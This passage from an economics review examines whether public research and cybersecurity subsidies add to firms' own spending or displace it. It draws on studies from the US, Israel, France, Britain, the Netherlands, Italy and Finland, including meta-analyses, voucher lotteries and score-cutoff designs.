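The US Small Business Innovation Research program requires federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside a share for small firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, tested whether these grants added to the firms' own research. Wallsten's instrument for a firm's awards was the total amount set aside by the agencies it could apply to. Agencies must spend the whole amount, so firms that can apply to agencies with larger set-asides tend to win more.

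A simple comparison linked awards to higher employment two years later, but the link disappeared once Wallsten used the instrument. Larger firms had won more awards, and the awards had not increased their employment.

The data covered 513 firms, but only the 81 listed on a stock exchange had to publish their research spending. Among those 81, each award reduced the firm's own research spending by about $530,000. An award was worth about $500,000, so the private response was about −$1.06 per dollar of subsidy, and total research spending was roughly unchanged.

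Wallsten's estimate implies full crowding out, but it is imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.2 to −2 for the private response, so the true displacement could have been mild. The instrument may also be imperfect, because firms that can apply to the best-funded agencies might depend largely on government-funded research and invest little of their own money, which would look like displacement. Wallsten controls for each firm's research spending in 1990, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

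### Small and large firms in Israel

Israel's largest research subsidy program paid half the budget of most approved projects, and firms repaid the money through royalties if a project succeeded commercially. Lach (2000), in *Do R&D Subsidies Stimulate or Displace Private R&D?*, calculates how such a grant can change a firm's own spending. For each shekel of subsidy, a firm spends one shekel more of its own money if it would not have carried out the project without the grant (a private response of +1), and one shekel less if it would have carried out the project anyway (−1).

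If nothing else in the firm changes, the average response shows how the money was divided between projects that needed the subsidy and projects that would have happened anyway. An average of zero would mean that half the money went to projects that would have happened anyway. A program can therefore have an average total effect of 1 even though half of its grants are deadweight.

A grant can also affect a firm's other projects. A firm short of engineers may close another project to staff the subsidized one. A firm that would have paid for the subsidized project anyway may spend the savings on another project it could not otherwise afford.

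The published version of the study, Lach (2002), found that each shekel of subsidy led small firms to spend 11 more shekels of their own on research, for a total increase of 12. In large firms, the estimated response of private spending was negative but not statistically significant. Because most of the money went to large firms, the average response was only 0.23 shekels per shekel of subsidy, which was also not significant.

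The result for small firms is hard to take at face value. The program's matching requirement accounts for one of the 11 shekels, and the other ten would have to be spent on research that the state did not support. Shared facilities and easier borrowing could explain some of this spending, but they seem unlikely to explain all ten shekels.

The average of +0.23 is more plausible. If projects were of fixed size and the subsidies did not affect other research, it would mean that about 62 percent of the money went to projects that would not otherwise have happened. However, Lach's working paper, which also used data on Israeli manufacturers in the 1990s, put the average at +0.41. The estimate fell by almost half between the two versions, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

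### Substitution in France and Britain

Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016), in *Additionality or crowding-out?*, used matching and difference-in-differences together to study French firms from 1993 to 2009. They redid the matching each year and required exact matches on categories such as size, industry and whether the firm had received subsidies before. They also separated small, medium and large subsidies, which many earlier studies had combined.

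They found no additionality in the narrow sense and, in many cases, displacement. Because they measured the firms' own spending, this means a private response of zero or less and a total effect of at most 1. Among firms that could also claim research tax credits, those with subsidies between €145,000 and €1.8 million spent significantly less of their own money than comparable firms. Only a few firms that received more than €10 million appeared to add to their own spending.

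These results depend on whether one looks at the level or the growth of spending. As Dimos and colleagues point out, the French study by Marino and colleagues found strong additionality in the level of firms' own research spending but notable crowding out in its growth. Marino and colleagues trust the growth results more, because looking at growth removes permanent differences between firms.

Ugur and Trushin matched subsidized and unsubsidized British firms in data from 1998 to 2012. Subsidies raised private research spending among start-ups and among young and small firms, but lowered it among old and large ones. The share of scientists and technicians in the firms' workforces followed the same pattern, so differences in how firms labeled their spending don't fully explain the result. In the 2022 version of the study, the effect among large and old firms was no longer significant.

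The 2018 version also found displacement in 2003–2004 and 2009–2012, after two financial crises. Aristei and colleagues report another study's finding that grants to small and medium-sized firms in Germany added to private research from 2006 to 2010, except in 2009, when they partly crowded it out. A firm whose revenue has collapsed may use a grant to protect the rest of its budget.

### Why earlier and later surveys disagree

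The dispute goes back to a study by Blank and Stigler of 1,564 American firms in 1951. As David and colleagues describe it, firms with government contracts had fewer scientists on private research for their size, which suggested displacement. When Blank and Stigler looked only at firms that did some research, the apparent displacement almost vanished. Among firms with more than 5,000 employees, public and private research appeared to rise together.

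David and colleagues surveyed some thirty studies from the following decades and called the findings ambivalent overall, though the more careful studies leaned toward crowding in. They chose not to calculate an average because the studies covered different countries, periods and kinds of support, and they feared a broad generalization would hide the clear cases of displacement.

Surveys of the evidence became more favorable over time. Ugur and Trushin report that an early survey found additionality in only 3 of 14 firm-level studies, and that a 2004 survey found it in 7 of 28. According to Fornaro, a 2014 survey by Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues found that about 60 percent of studies supported crowding in.

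Becker (2019), in *The impact of policy support on firms' innovation outcomes and business performance*, attributes the change partly to newer methods that correct for selection. This can't be the whole explanation, because Dimos and colleagues found that estimates of subsidy effects tend to be lower when researchers use difference-in-differences or instrumental variables, which can account for differences between firms that the data don't record, and higher when they make no correction for selection. Better methods alone should therefore have made subsidies look less effective over time.

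Dimos and colleagues offer two other explanations. Governments may have learned to choose projects better. Researchers may have become more inclined to publish positive results, because additionality was a new finding when displacement was already familiar from early studies.

### Correcting for publication bias

Publication bias arises when researchers and journals prefer results that are statistically significant or that fit their expectations. Suppose the true private response is +0.05. A large study with a standard error of 0.02 will often detect it. In a small study with a standard error of 0.2, the estimate must be about 0.4 or more, eight times the true value, to be significantly positive. If small studies with lower estimates stay unpublished, the average published estimate will be too high.

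This kind of selection leaves a pattern in the published results. Without it, the size of an estimate should have nothing to do with its precision. With it, less precise estimates tend to be larger. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically, can therefore fit the line

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error.

The slope β₁ measures the bias, and β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Dimos and colleagues convert the estimates to a common scale, then give more weight to precise ones and prevent studies that report dozens of estimates from dominating.

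The correction can treat a real difference as bias. If small studies mostly examine small firms, and small firms respond more strongly to subsidies, the same pattern will appear even if researchers publish everything. The meta-analysis therefore also accounted for differences in the firms, countries and methods studied. It found a modest upward bias in three of its four sets of results for subsidies, and the bias was larger in studies published from 2008 onward. It found no such bias for tax credits.

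### What the meta-analyses imply per dollar

Dimos and Pugh's 2016 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies published since 2000. Ugur and Trushin report that about 40 percent of its estimates indicated either crowding out or no significant effect. The meaning of "no effect" depends on which spending is measured, so this share is not a failure rate. No effect on total spending means full crowding out, but if a subsidy has no effect on a firm's own spending, total spending still rises by the full amount of the subsidy (a total effect of 1).

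The 2022 meta-analysis avoids this ambiguity by including only estimates of the firm's own spending. Of its 347 estimates for subsidies, from 25 studies, only 29 (8.4 percent) showed statistically significant displacement.

The 2016 analysis estimated an elasticity of 0.003, meaning that a firm spends 0.003 percent more of its own money when its subsidy is 1 percent larger. Dimos and colleagues put the subsidy at about one-fifth of the firm's own spending. At that ratio, a firm that spends $10 million of its own money receives $2 million. If the subsidy grows by 1 percent, or $20,000, the firm spends another $300 of its own, which is 1.5 cents for each additional dollar of subsidy.

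The 2022 analysis raised the elasticity to about 0.015. The same firm would then add $1,500, or 7.5 cents per dollar, which is the analysis's headline result. The increase came from using a model that lets both the true effect and the publication bias vary over time. Without that feature, the newer data also give 0.003. The difference between 1.5 and 7.5 cents deserves little weight because the estimate is based on 56 results from nine studies, only six of which concern subsidies.

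| Study | Private response | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| US small-business grants | −1.06 | −0.06 |
| Israel, small firms | +11 | 12 |
| Israel, average | +0.23 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| France, 1993–2009 | 0 or less | 1 or less |
| Meta-analysis, 2016 | +0.015 | 1.015 |
| Meta-analysis, 2022 | +0.075 | 1.075 |

*All rows measure the firm's own spending. The dollar figure for 2016 uses the 2022 ratio of subsidies to own spending.*

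On average, a dollar of research subsidy adds about a dollar of research and leads firms to spend very little more of their own money. This is much better than full displacement, but it is an average over very different grants. In a program that pays half the cost of each project, as Israel's did, an increase of $0.075 in private research spending per subsidy dollar could mean that only 54 percent of the subsidy money went to projects that would not have gone ahead without it.

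Fornaro's survey of roughly the last twenty years of research is more optimistic, concluding that both direct subsidies and tax credits crowd in private research spending. One of the Finnish studies it covers has a good source of variation in aid, because European Union rules allow more research aid in sparsely populated regions. That study also found that firms increased their own spending.

However, the survey uses "crowding in" for rather different results. It reports studies of Canadian and American firms in which each dollar of lost tax revenue led to more than a dollar of extra research, and a study of industries in 23 countries in which each dollar led to only about 24 cents. If the 24 cents include the research that the tax credit paid for, the total effect is 0.24 and the private response is −0.76. According to that study, this was only a short-run effect.

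Fornaro acknowledges that publication bias may have affected the conclusions, and the survey does not correct for it statistically. Business Finland, the government agency that awards such subsidies in Finland, funded the project. The survey is good evidence that most recent studies report positive effects, but the meta-analyses are a better guide to the size of those effects.

### Which firms and which designs add most

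The evidence on firm size is less consistent than the Israeli and British results suggest. Becker found substantial evidence that subsidies add more in small firms, which are more likely to be short of finance. But Marino and colleagues found more displacement in French firms with fewer than 100 workers, and the 2022 meta-analysis found weak evidence that subsidies do less for small and medium-sized firms than for large ones.

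The findings may differ partly because the studies define "small" differently. The French data leave out manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees, while the British gains appeared among start-ups as well as small firms. The benefit may therefore be concentrated among very small or new firms, which are the most likely to lack other sources of money. If so, a security funder would do better to look for signs that an applicant could not pay than to assume that every firm below some standard size limit needs help.

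There is somewhat more agreement that large grants can do worse than moderate ones. Becker describes an inverted U, in which low and especially intermediate levels of support stimulate private research and very high levels crowd it out. The French results partly fit this pattern, with stronger displacement for medium and large subsidies, except among the few firms with the very largest grants. Dimos and colleagues found some evidence that subsidies add more in manufacturing and less in high technology.

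The clearest finding on design comes from comparing two kinds of tax credit. Some credits apply to all research spending, while incremental credits apply only to spending above a baseline, usually based on earlier years. Dimos and colleagues found that incremental credits had a stronger link with additional private research in three of their four sets of results. An international comparison co-written by Fornaro also found them the most effective at raising research spending. A Dutch credit based on total spending led small firms to do more research, but its evaluators judged that it cost the state more than it was worth.

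This is what we would expect from the Gordon-Loeb example. French policy went in the opposite direction. Until 2004, the French tax credit paid half of the increase in a firm's research spending over the previous year. The government then added a payment based on the level of spending, and in 2008 it dropped the payment for increases. Marino and colleagues found that direct grants displaced more private money after the 2004 reform. That result concerns grants combined with a more generous credit, so it does not show which feature of the new credit caused the extra displacement.

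A security funder would need several years of comparable spending records to copy the incremental design. Tax authorities can at least require firms to account for research spending under a common definition, but security spending is often spread across budgets for computers, buildings and staff.

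## Experiments and score cutoffs in grant programmes

Researchers can match firms only on characteristics in their data, but a lottery makes winners and losers roughly similar in other ways too. Suppose 1,000 firms apply for 100 security grants of $4,000 each, and the funder picks the winners at random. Both groups will have about the same finances, plans and recent scares, and all of the firms wanted the grant. If losers spend an average of $10,000 on security and winners spend $13,000, including the grant, the total effect is 0.75 ($3,000 of extra spending per $4,000 grant). Chance can still produce a misleading difference, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference it is likely to produce.

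Few funders are willing to award grants at random, but many score applications and fund the best ones until the money runs out. Near the cutoff, selection is then close to random. If the last winner has 81 points and the first loser has 80, the gap probably reflects chance variation in grading as much as any difference between the firms. A score cutoff study, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, compares applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it.

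The researcher has to separate the effect of the grant from the effect of being a better applicant. Suppose a firm's security spending rises by $100 with each point of its application score, whether or not it wins a grant, and winning adds $3,000. If the average winner has 90 points and the average loser has 60, winners spend on average $6,000 more than losers, twice the effect of the grant. The researcher therefore fits one line to the losers' spending and another to the winners', extends both to the cutoff score, and measures the gap between them there, which is $3,000.

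The jump at the cutoff measures the grant's effect on marginal applicants, meaning those who scored close to it. Applicants with top scores may respond quite differently. Grants to marginal applicants will tend to add more than the average grant if the funder ranks projects by quality, because the best projects are also the most likely to attract private money. They will tend to add less if the funder ranks applicants by need, because those at the top could not have paid for the project themselves. A cutoff study is most useful for deciding whether to make a programme slightly larger or smaller, since that decision affects marginal applicants. A lottery covers the whole range of applicants, but neither method measures how firms that never applied would respond.

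### Voucher lotteries in the Netherlands and Manchester

In 2004, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs offered small and medium-sized firms 100 vouchers worth €7,500 each, which they could use to put a practical question to a university or another public research institute. *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) reports that 1,044 firms applied on the first day. The ministry's rules allowed it to draw lots only if the applications on a single day exceeded the budget, according to the Dutch economics journal ESB, so the experiment depended on the vouchers being far more popular than expected.

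Of the 71 winners who took part in a telephone survey, 62 (87 percent) commissioned a project during the voucher period, compared with 20 of the 242 losers surveyed (8 percent). So out of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have happened in that period, one paid for a project that would have happened anyway, and one went unused. Unused vouchers cost the government nothing, so about nine-tenths of the money it paid out went to additional projects.

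The vouchers did not require firms to contribute, and winners contributed nothing to about three-quarters of their projects. Few losers paid for a project either, so the vouchers probably had almost no effect on firms' own spending. Cornet and colleagues could not measure this effect because only one of the 20 losers with a project gave its price.

Winners were much more likely than losers to answer the survey (71 percent against 48 percent), which could distort the comparison. But even if none of the 29 missing winners had used their vouchers, 62 percent of all winners would have commissioned a project, far more than the losers' 8 percent. A bigger problem is that losers who took the same question to a private engineering firm were counted as having no project, so some of the "additional" projects may only have moved from a private supplier to a public one.

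The survey also asked firms what they would have done if the lottery had gone the other way. Of the winners who had used their vouchers, 76 percent said they would have commissioned fewer projects without one, and 86 percent of the losers said they would have commissioned more with one. Both figures are close to the 79-point difference in what the firms actually did. This is mildly encouraging for evaluators who can only ask recipients, although these firms were asked about a specific recent decision, which is easier to judge than how much a grant changed a whole security budget.

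*Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar lottery that the British innovation charity Nesta ran in Manchester. The lottery gave 150 of 672 applicants a £4,000 voucher for design, advertising or other creative services, and required each winner to add at least £1,000. Of the winners, 144 (96 percent) went ahead with their projects, compared with 36 (12 percent) of the 301 losers who answered the first survey.

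The Manchester figures allow a rough estimate of the private response. The average project cost £5,400, of which the winner paid £1,400. If losers' projects cost the same and losers paid the full cost, the average loser spent about £650 on such projects, while the average winner spent about £1,340 of its own money. Winners received an average of £3,840, so the private response is about +0.18. That would be mild crowding in, but the estimate covers only one kind of project, and a winner may have funded its £1,400 by cutting other spending.

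The estimate counts only projects that started within four to five months and used a creative business the firm had not worked with before. Fifteen of the firms that Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed said the voucher had led them to start their project earlier. In the Netherlands, about 11 percent of winners with a project would have commissioned the same one later. Some of the projects counted as additional were therefore only brought forward.

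The benefits in Manchester seem to have faded. Six months after the projects ended, 72 percent of winners and 56 percent of losers said they had recently introduced a new product or service. After another six months, the shares were 71 and 63 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed mostly because the losers' share rose, as one would expect if the voucher had mainly brought projects forward in time. The winners' lead in new processes also disappeared, but mostly because their own rate fell from 64 to 48 percent. Winners were also no more likely than losers to work with creative businesses later.

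Early results from the Netherlands were similar. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007) found that winners did not work with public research institutes more often in the following year and a half, though half of the 2004 winners did not respond to the survey.

Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, reached a much more favorable conclusion using official business records up to 2016. They report that winners had a 4 percent higher survival rate than losers, spent 12 percent more hours on research and employed 12 percent more people. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can stop visiting the university and still do more research of its own. However, a 12 percent rise in employment is surprisingly large for a €7,500 voucher, and both economists worked for the ministry responsible for the vouchers. Winners also used the Dutch research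 tax credit more often, so the state was helping to pay for some of the later research.

Governments now offer small firms similar vouchers for cybersecurity, as Finland has done. The lotteries suggest that such a voucher can cause many firms to order a security review they would not have ordered that year. They give much less reason to expect that the firm will pay for the next review itself. Cornet and colleagues also warn against applying the results of a small pilot to a large program, because the firms that apply on the first day may already have a question in mind.

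### Grants just above and below the cutoff

Bronzini and Iachini (2014), in *Are Incentives for R&D Effective?*, studied a research subsidy in northern Italy that went only to proposals that scored above a threshold. They compared the investment spending of firms on either side of it and found no significant increase overall. Small firms, however, increased their investment by about the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms did not increase theirs.

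The study measured total investment, including whatever the subsidy paid for. Among small firms, total investment rose by about the amount of the subsidy, so the firms' own spending barely changed. Among larger firms, total investment did not increase, which suggests full crowding out.

Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used a cutoff to study part of the American small-business program in which Wallsten had found full displacement. Firms compete for a first award of up to $150,000 to show that an idea can work, and the winners can apply for a second award of up to $1 million. Howell notes that the American program, unlike the Italian one, does not require firms to share the cost. Cost sharing evidently did not prevent displacement among the larger Italian firms.

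The comparison would fail if officials could move a favored applicant above the cutoff. Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, and a separate office sets the number of awards. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two awards, so applicants ranked next to each other were not always close in quality. Howell checked that firms just above and just below the cutoff had looked similar before the award.

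Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that a first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. Winners also produced about 250 percent more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and had about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would have had without the award.

None of these figures measures research spending. Growth shows that the money made a difference to the firm, but a firm that replaced its own research budget with the grant and spent the savings on salespeople would have grown too. The patents are better evidence that the research was additional. Evaluators of security grants should be equally careful with growth figures, since a company that replaces its own security budget with public money may grow by spending the savings elsewhere.

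Some of the money also went into higher pay. Payroll rose by 29 percent, much more than the number of employees, and average wages rose by about 11 percent. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of Howell's research, Howell suggests that firms short of cash had been promising employees higher pay later in exchange for lower pay now, and that the grant then helped them pay long-serving staff. A small firm could likewise use a security grant for salaries to raise the pay of a good engineer it already employs, which might keep that engineer from leaving but would not add another one.

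Although the second awards were nearly seven times as large as the first, they had much less effect. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. There were too few applicants for a cutoff comparison, so Howell compared winners with losers. If the winners were better firms to begin with, this comparison overstates the awards' effects, which makes the weak results more convincing.

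The larger second awards may have achieved little because the most promising firms had left the competition. Almost 40 percent of first-award winners never applied for a second, and firms that had raised venture capital were especially unlikely to apply. The rules discouraged them by barring firms that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors. The results therefore do not show that a large grant is wasted on a firm that did well with a small one.

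Europe modeled its SME Instrument on the American program but made the main grants much larger. They ranged from €0.5 million to €2.5 million and covered 70 percent of a project's cost in most fields. Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*, compared winners and losers in 176 competitions between 2014 and 2017, with applicants from more than 40 countries. As in the United States, the graders did not know how many applicants would win.

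The grants increased firms' investment, especially in intangible assets. They also raised citation-weighted patents by 15 to 31 percent, more than doubled the chance of attracting private equity, and had larger effects on smaller and younger firms. The increase in investment is evidence against full crowding out, but partial crowding out remains possible, because a €1 million grant could raise investment by only €600,000 and still produce a clear jump at the cutoff.

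The European program shows that firms needed the money and not just the approval. Applicants that the graders considered good enough, but that the program had no money left to fund, received a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to help them find other funding. Santoleri and colleagues found that firms with the certificate did no better than other rejected applicants. Howell also concluded that the American awards probably did not work by advertising a firm's quality to investors.

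| Program | Comparison | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch vouchers | Lottery | Projects, later research and jobs | About 8 in 10 vouchers additional |
| Manchester vouchers | Lottery | Projects, later innovation | 84 points more projects, innovation gap faded |
| Northern Italy | Cutoff | Investment spending | Small firms added about the subsidy, larger ones nothing detectable |
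| US energy, first award | Cutoff | Patents, jobs, revenue, venture capital | Large gains |
| US energy, second award | Winners against losers | Patents, jobs, revenue | More patents, no detectable growth |
| European SME Instrument | Cutoff | Investment spending, patents, growth | Gains, larger for small and young firms |

### When a defense budget rises

Lotteries and cutoffs isolate the effect of a grant on an individual firm. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen instead studied changes in government funding for whole industries. Simply comparing industries would reintroduce the selection problem, because governments choose which ones to support.

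Moretti and colleagues used defense research budgets as an instrument because these budgets depend more on wars and politics than on the commercial prospects of any one industry. When a country increases its defense research budget, an industry that usually receives a large share of it, such as aerospace, gains much more than one that receives little. They predicted each industry's public funding from the national defense total, then examined whether private research rose and fell with the predicted funding.

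Their estimate that 10 percent more government-financed research leads to 5 or 6 percent more private research is far larger than the estimates in meta-analyses of ordinary subsidies. If the firm in the earlier example, which spends $10 million of its own money and receives $2 million, gets a 10 percent larger subsidy, it receives another $200,000. A 5 percent response means it spends another $500,000 of its own, or $2.50 per additional public dollar. The 2022 meta-analysis implies 7.5 cents per dollar.

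Several differences could explain the gap. An estimate for an industry includes firms that received no public money but learned from those that did. A defense program can also last long enough to justify a new laboratory, whereas a small grant usually ends with its project. And a company that does research for an air force may spend its own money in the hope of selling the aircraft later, but the recipient of a grant for door locks or network monitoring has no such sales to expect.

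Using defense research budgets as an instrument is also a problem because a government that raises its research budget often buys more weapons too, and the extra sales could lead firms to do more research even without the research money. This method would be even harder to defend for security subsidies. A wave of attacks can lead a government to increase subsidies and companies to spend more of their own money, so a researcher who used the public budget as an instrument would attribute the effect of the attacks to the subsidy.

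More private research also does not guarantee that the public money was well spent. Fornaro's survey cites Fieldhouse and Mertens, who found that increases in US government research outside defense raised productivity after more than eight years, but found no comparable effect for defense research. Another study in the survey estimates that government research spending during the space race raised output by only about 40 cents per dollar.

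### Using subsidy tiers to measure deadweight

Comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff for winning a grant shows what happens without the subsidy. Many programs also have thresholds at which the subsidy only gets smaller, and these can show how many people would have accepted less. Boomhower and Davis (2014), in *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, studied a Mexican program that paid households to replace old appliances with efficient ones. The payment depended on the household's past electricity use, so two households with almost identical use could receive different offers.

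More households took part when the payment was larger, but most of them would have taken part for much less. Boomhower and Davis estimate that about half of all participants would have bought the efficient appliance without a subsidy.

A tiered security grant would allow the same calculation. Suppose a government offers $10,000 to firms with fewer than 50 employees, and $6,000 to firms with 50 or more, to install the same basic safeguards. Near the threshold, 30 of every 100 eligible firms accept the larger offer and 24 of every 100 accept the smaller one. If the firms are otherwise alike, 24 of the 30 firms that took $10,000, or 80 percent, would have done the work for $6,000.

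The larger payment is then a very expensive way to protect more firms. For every 100 eligible firms, it raises the total cost from $144,000 to $300,000 and brings in six more firms, at $26,000 for each additional firm. An official who divided the total cost by the number of participants would get only $10,000 per firm.

Estimating how many firms would have acted without a subsidy requires a further assumption. The extra $4,000 raised participation by 6 firms per 100. If each dollar has the same effect at every subsidy level, removing the remaining $6,000 would lower participation by another 9, from the observed 24 to 15. Half of the 30 firms in the upper tier would then have installed the safeguards without any subsidy. This estimate is an extrapolation, because no firm in the example was offered less than $6,000. A third tier at $2,000 would make it much more reliable.

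The threshold needs care because a firm with 49 employees might delay a hire to keep qualifying for the larger payment, and labor laws often change at round numbers too. Past electricity use was a better basis for the Mexican tiers because households could not change it afterwards. A security funder could use last year's headcount, or a risk score it calculated before announcing the payments, and check whether suspiciously many firms fall just on the side of the cutoff that qualifies for more money.

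For a matching grant, the researcher would compare spending instead of participation. If firms with a risk score of 70 or more receive a 75 percent match and those below receive 50 percent, the jump in total spending at 70 measures how much the higher match adds. This requires records from firms on both sides of the cutoff, including those that declined the offer, and agencies rarely have a reason to collect them after a programme has begun.

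### Why small firms tend to add more

The Italian and European studies found larger effects among small firms, as Lach did in Israel. In the American energy program, first awards also had larger effects on small and young firms, and each earlier award a firm had won reduced the effect on its patents by about 20 percent. NBER's summary reports signs that such awards from both the Energy Department and the Air Force crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. This makes Wallsten's result less surprising, because the spending data came only from firms listed on a stock exchange.

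Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2025), in *Making Subsidies Work*, found an important exception in a large Italian programme of investment subsidies that ranked applicants partly by fixed rules and partly by the preferences of local politicians. The state paid less for each job it created in large firms than in small ones. Jobs per euro is a different measure from added investment per euro, so this does not directly contradict Bronzini and Iachini, but it does show that small firms do not always respond more to subsidies.

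The most common explanation for the usual pattern is that small firms cannot raise money. Howell found stronger effects among firms with less access to finance, and Santoleri and colleagues found them in industries that depend more on outside funding. If this is the whole explanation, a grant to a large company with plenty of cash will mostly replace its own spending. A funder could then get more security from such a company only by lowering the price of protection it would not otherwise buy, for example by matching its spending above a baseline.

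Large firms may also be more likely to propose projects that would go ahead without a grant. They have staff who can keep a list of worthwhile projects ready for the next call for applications, whereas a small firm's first proposal is more likely to be an untested idea that no bank or investor would fund. Selection committees can reduce additionality further by choosing the safest projects. Bakhshi and colleagues cite a European Commission project which found that support for small manufacturers had positive effects when firms received it at random, but not when standard programmes selected the recipients.

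On this explanation, a subsidy to a large company could still add a lot if it paid for the right thing. Even a very rich company will decline a safeguard that costs it more than it saves, however much the safeguard would help its customers. The Air Force results in NBER's summary suggest that the choice of project matters. Awards for narrowly specified technologies had no measurable effect, whereas awards that let firms propose their own ideas led to more patents and venture capital. This held even among firms that applied to both kinds of competition, so differences between applicants cannot be the only reason. A funder of security may need to specify more than the Air Force did in its open competitions, because a company left to choose its own project could choose one it already planned to fund the following year.

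The remaining possibility is that the grants were too small to matter to large firms, or that their effect was too small for researchers to detect. If 100 large firms each invest about $200 million a year, give or take $20 million, and each receives a $1 million grant and invests all of it in addition to what it had planned, average investment rises by $1 million. But a comparison with 100 similar firms without grants would typically be off by almost $3 million by chance. Researchers would find no significant effect even though each grant dollar raised total investment by a full dollar.

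A grant's absolute size explains little about its effect. The American first awards of up to $150,000 had large effects, while Santoleri and colleagues report that the European program's smallest grants, of €50,000, had no detectable effect. Grants of up to €2.5 million worked well in Europe, but second awards of up to $1 million had little effect in the United States. Size relative to the recipient's budget seems more relevant. If a grant exceeds what a company would otherwise have spent on a project, and the company must spend it on that project, at least some of the spending is additional.

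These explanations are hard to separate because the same firms tend to be small, young, short of cash and new to public grants, but the difference matters for large recipients. If large firms add little because they already have the money, a bigger grant will mostly waste more money. If past grants were too small to have a detectable effect, the evidence of displacement is weaker than it looks. A funder could learn more by examining individual projects than by waiting for a change in the company's total spending. For example, it could ask for internal budget papers that predate the subsidy and check whether the company had already approved, postponed or rejected the project.

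## Evaluations of cybersecurity and building security grants

Evaluators of security grants have mostly had to ask recipients what they would have done without the money. The most direct answers come from Finland, where the Transport and Communications Agency, Traficom, ran two cybersecurity grant programs for companies between 2022 and 2024. The same consultants evaluated both programs and asked each group of recipients almost the same question.

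### Technology grants in Finland

The smaller program gave €2 million to 50 small and medium-sized firms to help them adopt advanced security technology. Grants averaged about €40,000, with a maximum of €60,000, and each firm had to pay at least a quarter of the cost. *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Coordination Centre* (Uitto, Halme and colleagues, 2025) surveyed all 50 firms, and 44 replied. Of the firms that answered, 28 percent said they would have done little or none of their project without the grant, 65 percent said they would have done part of it or a smaller version, and 7 percent said they would have done most or all of it.

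The evaluators combine the first two groups and report that 93 percent would have carried out the measures only partially or not at all. Most of that figure is the 65 percent who answered "part". That answer covers very different cases, since a firm could choose it whether it would have bought one of ten planned tools or five.

It is still possible to put limits on the additional share, meaning the share of the subsidized work that would not otherwise have happened. The next option was "most", so suppose that firms chose "part" if they would have done less than half of the work without the subsidy. Each of their projects was then between 50 and 100 percent additional. Suppose also that "little or nothing" means fully additional, "most" means at most half additional, and "all" means not additional. If the projects were of equal size, the additional share is between about 61 percent (28 percent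 plus half of 65 percent) and about 96 percent.

The lower limit depends heavily on how firms understood "part". The option also mentioned carrying out the measures on a smaller scale, so a firm that would have done 80 percent of the work might well have chosen it. If "part" can mean anything short of the whole project, the lower limit falls to 28 percent.

Much of the money went to salaries, which makes additionality harder to judge. According to Traficom's *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Coordination Centre* (2025), a summary of the same evaluation, salaries made up about €1.4 million of the €2.5 million in project costs. A firm would have paid its existing staff anyway, so the grant added security only if they would otherwise have done other work. Staff time is also harder to verify than a purchase such as a monitoring system, because a timesheet shows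 only that an employee recorded hours under the project's name.

The summary also describes about €0.9 million of purchased IT services as additional demand. This figure includes everything the firms bought, even though most of the firms said they would have done part of the work without the grant.

The evaluators suggest that grants of around €20,000 could be equally effective and would reach more firms. They may mean that a firm with a €60,000 grant would have done the same project for €20,000, in which case two-thirds of its grant was deadweight. Or they may mean that three small projects achieve more than one large project, which would not be evidence of deadweight. They did not compare the results of larger and smaller grants, so neither claim can be tested with their data.

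Uitto and colleagues acknowledge that their data can indicate the direction of the program's effects but not the size, and that they could not carry out a counterfactual analysis. The summary nevertheless concludes that the program had "a clear additionality". The survey does support the weaker claim that few recipients thought their grant had made no difference.

### What the Finnish voucher figures mean

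The larger program, the information security voucher, gave €6 million to 313 companies in sectors that Finnish society depends on, such as energy, food and healthcare. Officials preparing the program stressed that the money should not replace normal business spending. Small and medium-sized firms could get up to €15,000 without contributing anything themselves, and companies of any size could get up to €100,000 if they paid at least 30 percent of the cost. *Tietoturvan kehittämisen tuen arviointi* (Uitto, Halme and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation available only in Finnish apart from its abstract, draws on replies from 114 recipients, or 36 percent.

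| Grants | Replies | Little or nothing | Part | Most | All | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology grants | 44 | 28% | 65% | 5% | 2% | 61–96% |
| Vouchers up to €15,000 | about 102 | 20% | 71% | 7% | 2% | 56–95% |
| Vouchers up to €100,000 | about 12 | 9% | 75% | 8% | 8% | 47–88% |

*What recipients said they would have done without the grant. The last column assumes that "part" means less than half.*

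According to the abstract, 91 percent of firms with small vouchers said that without support they would have carried out only part of the project or none of it. For large vouchers, the abstract gives a figure of 16 percent for measures that would have gone ahead anyway. A reader could easily take these figures to mean 91 percent additionality for small grants and a serious deadweight problem for large ones.

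The 91 percent consists of 20 percent who would have done little or nothing and 71 percent who would have done part of the project. Answers of "little or nothing" were less common for the small vouchers than for the technology grants, although the headline figures, 91 and 93 percent, are almost identical.

The 16 percent appears to represent two firms, because only about 12 companies with large vouchers replied. One would have done everything anyway and the other most of it. In their conclusions, the evaluators nevertheless describe the whole 16 percent as firms that would have carried out the measures on the same scale.

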